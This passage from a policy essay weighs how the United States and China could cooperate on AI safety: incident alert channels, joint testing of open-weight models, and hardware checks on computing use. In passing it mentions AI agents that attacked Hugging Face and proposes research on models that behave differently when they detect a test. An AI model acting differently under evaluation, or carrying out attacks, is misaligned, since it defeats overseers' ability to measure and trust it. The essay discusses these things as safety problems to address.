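For the last problem, neither country has a reliable method to write into a protocol. Sheehan points out that even the world's leading AI scientists don't know how to keep the technology safe as it becomes more powerful. Researchers are more likely to make progress if they can compare test methods and explain which attempts failed. RAND's advice would rule out much of this exchange, although the common benefit could be largest here.

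Incident reporting could also be valuable because the United States may learn more from China than China learns from it. RAND notes that all three Chinese AI regulations in force in early 2025 required some form of incident reporting, while American officials were still unsure how to design such a system. Sheehan adds that China has four years' experience registering and testing models and changing its rules as the technology develops. American officials could study which reports Chinese regulators had found useful without revealing anything about American models.

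RAND concedes that some non-technical talks could also be risky, because they could give Chinese organisations the confidence to use AI in more dangerous settings. Its advice also assumes that the United States is clearly ahead in technical safety research and would give away more than it received. Eighteen months later, Sheehan wrote that the American lead in tests and safeguards was far from guaranteed and that the next breakthrough might come from China. If it does, and the United States has kept to non-technical subjects, it may have to wait until Chinese researchers publish their work.

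## Designing joint projects that neither side counts as a loss

Some members of Congress go much further than RAND, believing that almost any technical cooperation on AI helps China catch up. In January 2025, Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill that would bar American companies from doing AI research in China or with Chinese companies. His office described the goal as "cutting China off from American ingenuity" in *Hawley Introduces Legislation to Decouple American AI Development from Communist China*. The text published by the U.S. Senate (2025) would forbid Americans from advancing AI capabilities in China, so its effect on a joint safety test could depend on how much the test also advanced capabilities there. AGORA, a database of AI laws, lists the bill as proposed but not enacted in its entry *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025* (2025).

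In testimony to a House committee, the Washington think tank FDD (2026) compared selling AI technology to China with selling it the propulsion systems that keep American nuclear submarines quiet. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China, wants to restrict distillation to preserve the American lead, according to the committee's *Moolenaar Supports Trump Administration's Actions to Stop China's AI Theft*. Both treat any gain in Chinese capability as an American loss, though neither was discussing joint safety work.

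Scott Bessent, who negotiated the AI dialogue for the United States, likewise said in June that America's biggest risk on AI is China getting ahead (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In September he warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the race (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*). A government that took this literally would reject any project that improved Chinese models, however many accidents it prevented. Bessent still wants to exchange testing practices, so he presumably expects China to learn little from them that would help it win.

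Former American officials who support talks also appeal to the national interest. Jeannette Chu, who handled export controls at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, said that Washington can learn from talks where China is going with AI and what has worked there. Chow reported that Chu also said Americans who refused to talk would lose the ability to understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it". This argument may persuade Congress, but Chinese officials can read it too, and it gives them a reason to reveal less.

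Other Americans want more than talks. Senator Maria Cantwell and 16 colleagues asked Trump to negotiate a formal agreement on guardrails and on standards for testing frontier models, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) recommends that the two countries define urgent safety concerns and share AI research. *The Hawley Act Threatens AI Innovation* (Gupta and Reddie, 2025) argues that cutting ties could damage America's technical lead.

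Xi said in Shenzhen that China and the United States should coordinate more closely against AI safety risks, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). In China Daily's *Experts see scope for China-US cooperation on AI risks* (2026), Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University, suggested naming the responsible departments and holding regular discussions between officials and technical experts. Zhou Bo, also a researcher at Tsinghua, hoped for common rules, if possible.

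But some in China suspect that safety talks would preserve the American lead. 玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian), the commentary account that later set out an agenda for the November round, warned that the talks could become another attempt to contain China's technological rise, according to *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026). Washington has justified blacklists and chip controls on national security grounds, and Chinese officials could expect it to use AI safety the same way.

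A complete ban on cooperation would make sense only if everything useful the two countries could share also made Chinese models dangerously more powerful. The rescue satellites and the coded locks on nuclear weapons show that rivals can sometimes help each other with safety without making each other much more powerful. Opponents are right, though, that calling a project "safety" doesn't make it harmless. The risk depends a lot on how the partners design the project.

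### Limiting what each side shows

In an interface-only design, the partners agree on how their parts connect, as Apollo and Soyuz engineers did with the docking mechanism, and keep the rest private. For AI testing, the interface could be a common format for questions, answers and scores. Each country would test its own models in its own laboratories and send the results to the other.

The drawback is that neither side could investigate a surprising result. If a Chinese model completed far fewer hacking exercises than an American one, the Americans couldn't tell whether the model was less capable or the testers had tried less hard. They would then ask for more information, as NASA had to ask about the air supply on Soyuz. Critics can therefore object that an interface seldom stays narrow. The partners could reduce this problem by agreeing in advance which follow-up questions each side will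 answer.

The two states could also work on the same problem in parallel and exchange only their results. To keep either side from changing its results after seeing the other's, each would first send a hash, a short code calculated from its finished file. Both sides would then exchange files and check that each one matches its code, since a changed file would produce a different code.

Parallel work keeps most tacit knowledge within each country, and a result is more convincing when two teams reach it independently. But parallel work costs about twice as much, and engineers who never meet are less likely to hear about each other's failed attempts. Castro (2025) argues in *China, US can compete and cooperate on AI* that the two countries don't need to duplicate the basic science of AI safety. A hash also can't prove that a file is complete, so either side could leave out its best discovery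 without the other noticing.

If the partners test an open-weight model that both already have, neither has to give the other access to a closed model. But the findings may be less useful, because the strongest American models are closed and may have different weaknesses. The main objection is that working together could reveal the testers' elicitation methods, which can be more sensitive than the model because they also work on other models. The partners would keep most of these methods private if they tested the model in parallel.

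### Neutral hosts and equal staffing

A neutral host such as Singapore could receive test questions from one rival and a model from the other, run the test on its own computers and return only the scores, so neither rival would see the other's material. Singapore has its own AI safety institute and has already brought American and Chinese researchers together to write the Singapore Consensus.

The host would need excellent testers. It would also need very good security, because it would hold secrets that both countries' spies would want. Both governments would also have to trust it not to favour the other. If American and Chinese testers travelled to Singapore and worked side by side, the location would do little to limit what they learned from each other.

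A neutral host can't protect a project from politics either. In 1972 the United States, the Soviet Union and ten other countries founded a research institute near Vienna to study problems such as energy and pollution. The Reagan administration withdrew government support in the early 1980s, and American scientists had to use private money to maintain the country's membership.

Both governments say they want reciprocity. Bessent spoke of "balance and reciprocity" in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, and Xi described the new relationship as based on "respect, fairness and reciprocity". In a joint project, reciprocity could mean each country sends the same number of people and gives the other's visitors similar access.

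The quotas of the Soviet-American exchanges showed that exchanging equal numbers of people doesn't by itself make the learning equal. The partners would also need to match the participants' skills and access, which is hard when their laboratories differ. If an American company opened a closed frontier model to Chinese testers, a Chinese company that already publishes its models would have little similar to offer. It might offer its internal safety records instead, but the two sides would have to agree that these were worth as much.

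Strict reciprocity also lets the more secretive partner decide how much both sides learn. In 1994, the US Energy Department kept a Chinese delegation out of the Nevada test site. If China had insisted on equal access, Siegfried Hecker would probably not have toured China's main weapons laboratory that October, and the United States would have missed valuable information.

### Stages and learning logs

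Dividing a project into small stages limits how much a country can lose before it notices a problem. Suppose the United States expects to disclose 10 units of knowledge over five equal stages. If it finds after two stages that China is using the results for weapons, it can stop with only 4 units disclosed. Each stage should also produce something useful to both countries, so that neither must wait until the end of the project for its share of the common benefit.

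In China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution proposes that the two countries start gradually, with "selective sharing" of limited information about incidents, rather than first negotiating detailed disclosure rules. This sharing would include discussions of incidents that are already public.

Dividing a project into more stages requires more negotiations and gives its opponents more chances to end it. Stopping also can't erase what the rival has already learned. The last stage is especially vulnerable, because a partner that withholds its results can no longer lose the other's future cooperation. If both expect this, they may start withholding results earlier. Leaving the number of stages open would help. ITER's founding agreement makes leaving difficult, which suits a reactor that would be worth little half-built. Such a rule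 would suit a testing project much less, because a government would have to keep working with a rival that was misusing the results.

The governments need some record of what each side has learned so that they can decide whether to continue. After every session, participants could write down what was new to them, whether they could have learned it elsewhere and how they might use it. Soviet exchange visitors already had to report to their own authorities on what they had seen.

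A government is unlikely to give a rival an honest learning log, because it would reveal what the country hadn't known before and what it planned to do with the knowledge. Each government could keep its own log private, while the two sides jointly recorded what they had shown each other. Both could check the joint record because both had been in the room. They would review it together after each stage, and each government would compare it with its private log before agreeing to the next stage.

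Such records take time to write, and spies or AI agents could use a full description of a tester's method. The joint record should therefore list the subject of a demonstration and who attended, but not explain how to repeat it.

### Making up for an unequal gain

If one country still gains more, it could compensate the other with money or a second project. In the earlier illustration, joining left country A 1 unit worse off, but country B gained enough to pay A more than that and still benefit. The United States paid Russia for the flights to Mir, though the money also served other American aims.

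For AI, the two countries might link a joint test from which China would learn more to an exchange about incident reporting, where Chinese regulators have more experience. The second project would make up for what the United States gave up in the first. But the partners would have to agree on how much reporting experience a testing method was worth, and a delay in one project could hold up the other. Compensation also fails if the rival has learned something with serious military uses, such as how to make a missile more accurate, because money doesn't make the missile less dangerous.

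Thorbecke warns against another kind of link, in which a government trades tariffs or access to chips for promises on AI safety. A dispute over soybeans could then interrupt work on preventing AI accidents. Global Times reported that the first AI dialogue took place within trade consultations, so the subjects are already close. However, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Washington kept chip export controls out of its September proposal. Linking two safety projects seems less risky than linking either one to trade, because both would serve the same purpose.

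### Three possible projects compared

The table below rates three projects on disclosure and absorption. Disclosure is how much the partners would have to show each other beyond the baseline. Absorption is how much of this they could take in and use at home. The ratings are judgements based on evidence from earlier projects and the state of AI in both countries.

| Project | Disclosure | Absorption | Common benefit |
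|---|---|---|---|
| Incident alert channel | Low | High for both | Medium |
| Joint testing of open-weight models for misuse risk | Medium | High for both | Medium |
| Hardware checks on computing use | Medium | Low for China, medium for the United States | Low now, high if the two governments agree on limits |

### The incident alert channel

The two governments have agreed to create a warning channel but haven't published its rules. Each side would disclose little if warnings contained only what defenders needed, such as which systems were under attack and how to block the attacker. Both countries could easily use this information, so neither would gain much from being the better learner. The common benefit is medium because a quick warning could stop a serious attack, but only if one side sends it and the other acts on it.

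The channel could give Washington early warning of attacks that use Chinese models, which Bessent called "dangerous," according to AsiaOne. Beijing has at least as much reason to want warnings from the United States, because American laboratories have the most capable models and the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were OpenAI's.

Neither government can report an incident it hasn't heard about. Thorbecke notes that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, has wondered what would have happened if the company had kept the July attack secret. China already requires some incident reporting, so its government may hear about more cases than the American government does. If China then sent more warnings than it received, it might wrongly conclude that Washington was hiding incidents.

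The channel would be a net loss for the United States if a warning exposed a flaw in an American model and Chinese hackers exploited it before engineers could repair it. It would be a net loss for China if Washington used Chinese reports to justify new sanctions that harmed China more than the warnings helped it. The governments could reduce the first risk by describing only the symptoms of an incident until the developer had repaired the flaw. They could also promise not to use warnings as evidence for sanctions, but this would be hard to enforce because officials could always cite another reason for the sanctions.

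Zhou wants clear rules for when one side should contact the other. The governments could also test the line with a routine monthly message, which would show whether anyone answers and reveal almost nothing else. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) similarly argues that Washington and Beijing need to get into the habit of talking before an emergency.

### Joint testing of open-weight models

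The two countries could test one Chinese and one American open-weight model, so that neither country's industry bore all the criticism. The tests would examine whether the models helped people make biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks. Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), which draws on seven years of unofficial dialogue about AI and national security, identifies both dangers as shared concerns. Castro also recommends joint attempts to get models to do harm, under academic or international supervision and with strict protection of intellectual property.

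Testing could proceed in four steps:

1. The partners agree on a list of tasks but leave out any that would reveal secret knowledge about weapons.
2. Each team tests both models at home with its own methods.
3. The teams exchange their scores at the same time, together with the number of attempts and the tools they allowed.
4. They meet to discuss only the tasks on which their scores differ widely.

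Disclosure is medium because the models are public, but the discussion in the last step could reveal valuable methods. Absorption is high in both countries, since their engineers already work with similar models. The partners need some trust to believe each other's scores, although Castro writes that work like this requires "only technical competence and coordination", not trust. A difference in technical competence could also let one side learn more.

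The common benefit is medium because nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release. Developers could use the findings only to improve their next models and to warn defenders. Only five of China's ten leading developers had published safety test results with any model in the past year, according to figures from the research group Concordia AI that Thorbecke cites. People in both countries would still be safer if joint tests persuaded the others to test before releasing models.

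Washington would worry most about the hacking tasks. Suppose the American team gets a model to complete 45 of 100 tasks and the Chinese team only 20. The Chinese would learn from the scores alone that better methods exist, and at the meeting they would ask what those methods were. If the Americans explained them and China used them to attack American networks, the project could be a net loss for the United States. The partners could start with biological risks instead and discuss why a method worked without sharing the instructions.

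Beijing would worry about losing customers abroad. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics said at an institute event that Chinese developers can influence the world market without matching American companies at every point on the frontier, China Daily reported. If American officials publicised only the Chinese model's flaws and pressed other countries to stop using it, the loss of customers could outweigh the added safety for China. An agreement to publish both models' results together would help, but either side could still choose which results to emphasise.

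If these tests went well, the partners could try something harder. At the Brookings event where Chan spoke, Matt Sheehan suggested technical exchanges on models that behave differently when they detect a test, and on building closed environments that can contain a model. He thought these exchanges could improve safety without binding either country to limits.

### Hardware checks on computing use

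Hardware checks would show whether a training run stayed within an agreed limit on computing power. A device on the cables between chips could measure how much data the chips exchange. Chips training a large model together exchange far more data than chips answering separate questions from users. The device would report an estimate of the computing power used, without copying the model or its data.

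The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, called for international funding of verification research in September 2024. The common benefit of this research is low for now because the United States and China have no agreed limit to check. At Shenzhen, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, said at the Brookings event that arms control was the wrong framework at this stage, partly because the necessary data did not exist. Joint research could produce some of that data. The common benefit would be high if the governments later wanted to slow AI development together, because neither could safely do so without checking the other.

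The level of disclosure is medium. American engineers might have to explain how chips record their activity and resist tampering, while China might have to reveal how much computing power it has and where. China would learn little that would help it make better chips, because its main problem is manufacturing. American officials could more easily use what they learned about Chinese data centres, for instance to look for smuggled chips.

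The project would be a net loss for the United States if Chinese engineers learned how to disable security features that also protect American military computers. It would be a net loss for China if the device secretly sent information to American intelligence, or if inspections led to the seizure of chips China couldn't replace. Beijing might also object that an equal percentage cut in computing power would preserve an American lead of about nine to one.

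The partners could protect themselves against sabotage by building ten identical devices together. Each country would choose three at random to take apart at home, and the remaining four would go into data centres. If someone put the same hidden transmitter in all ten, both countries would have a chance to find it. Inspectors could miss a flaw planted in only one device, but the saboteur couldn't be sure that device would end up in a data centre.

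An open design would help too. In 1997 the American standards agency invited the world's cryptographers to propose a new encryption method and to attack each other's proposals. Two Belgians won, and people around the world now use their method. The same agency later had to withdraw a method for generating random numbers because experts suspected that American intelligence had built a weakness into it. China and the United States would each be right to examine the other's designs carefully for this reason.

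The two countries also use increasingly different chips. Bessent said that the most advanced chip China could buy with a licence was Nvidia's H200, and that Chinese companies had ordered few because they were trying to build their own supply. A device that measures traffic from outside could work with several kinds of chips and would let both countries disclose less about their designs.

### Checking a claim of equal gain

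Even with good records of what they showed each other, two governments would struggle to verify that they had learned equally. They could try testing their engineers before and after a project. Suppose each team has to find 50 hidden flaws in an unfamiliar model. The American team finds 30 before the project and 36 in a similar test afterwards, while the Chinese team improves from 24 to 34. In both countries, colleagues who stayed at home and read only public reports find 4 more flaws in the second test than in the first. Subtracting those 4, the project taught the Americans to find 2 more flaws and the Chinese 6 more.

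This measure is fair only if everyone does their best, but both teams have a reason to find fewer flaws than they could in the second test, because a country that appears to have learned little can demand compensation or further access. The test also wouldn't show what the engineers did with their new skill. One country might use it only to repair models while the other passes it on to its armed forces.

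The governments could look for other signs, such as changes in published models, scientific papers and safety procedures, but these would miss secret uses, as patents and citations do. Inspectors would need access to military laboratories to find secret uses, and they could learn far more there than the joint project had revealed. Checking that the gains are equal could therefore harm both sides more than an unequal gain would.

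They could check more modest claims, such as whether both sides received the same files, showed what they had promised and kept to the agreed subjects. That may be enough, since a country can avoid a net loss without gaining as much as the other.

### Why a perceived loss can end a useful project

Each government knows exactly what it has shown its rival but can only guess how much the rival has understood. Suppose two countries each disclose 10 units of knowledge and each absorbs 4 of the other's. If each assumes that its rival absorbed all 10, both will conclude that they are 6 units behind, even though they gained the same amount.

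This mistake is more likely in safety work because nobody sees the accidents it prevents, while a lost secret can become a news story with a named suspect. After the Cox Committee's accusations, the American and Chinese weapons laboratories stopped working together even on protecting nuclear material, which both countries considered useful.

AI projects would face similar pressure. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) quotes Trump as saying that "whoever wins with AI wins". US officials may take the blame for approving a joint test if a Chinese model improves the following month, even if the two events are unrelated, but they are unlikely to take the blame for an accident that a test they refused might have prevented. Chinese officials also have reason to be cautious, since critics at home could accuse them of helping Washington contain China.

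The partners could prepare for such accusations by agreeing at the start on a short public statement of what each side expects to gain, and updating it after each stage. Independent experts with security clearances in each country could investigate claims of harm, as Admiral Jeremiah's panel did after China acquired warhead secrets. Their findings might not convince committed opponents, and publishing them could expose the experts' sources. But without an agreed statement of the benefits, someone who wants to end the project might be the first to describe it publicly.
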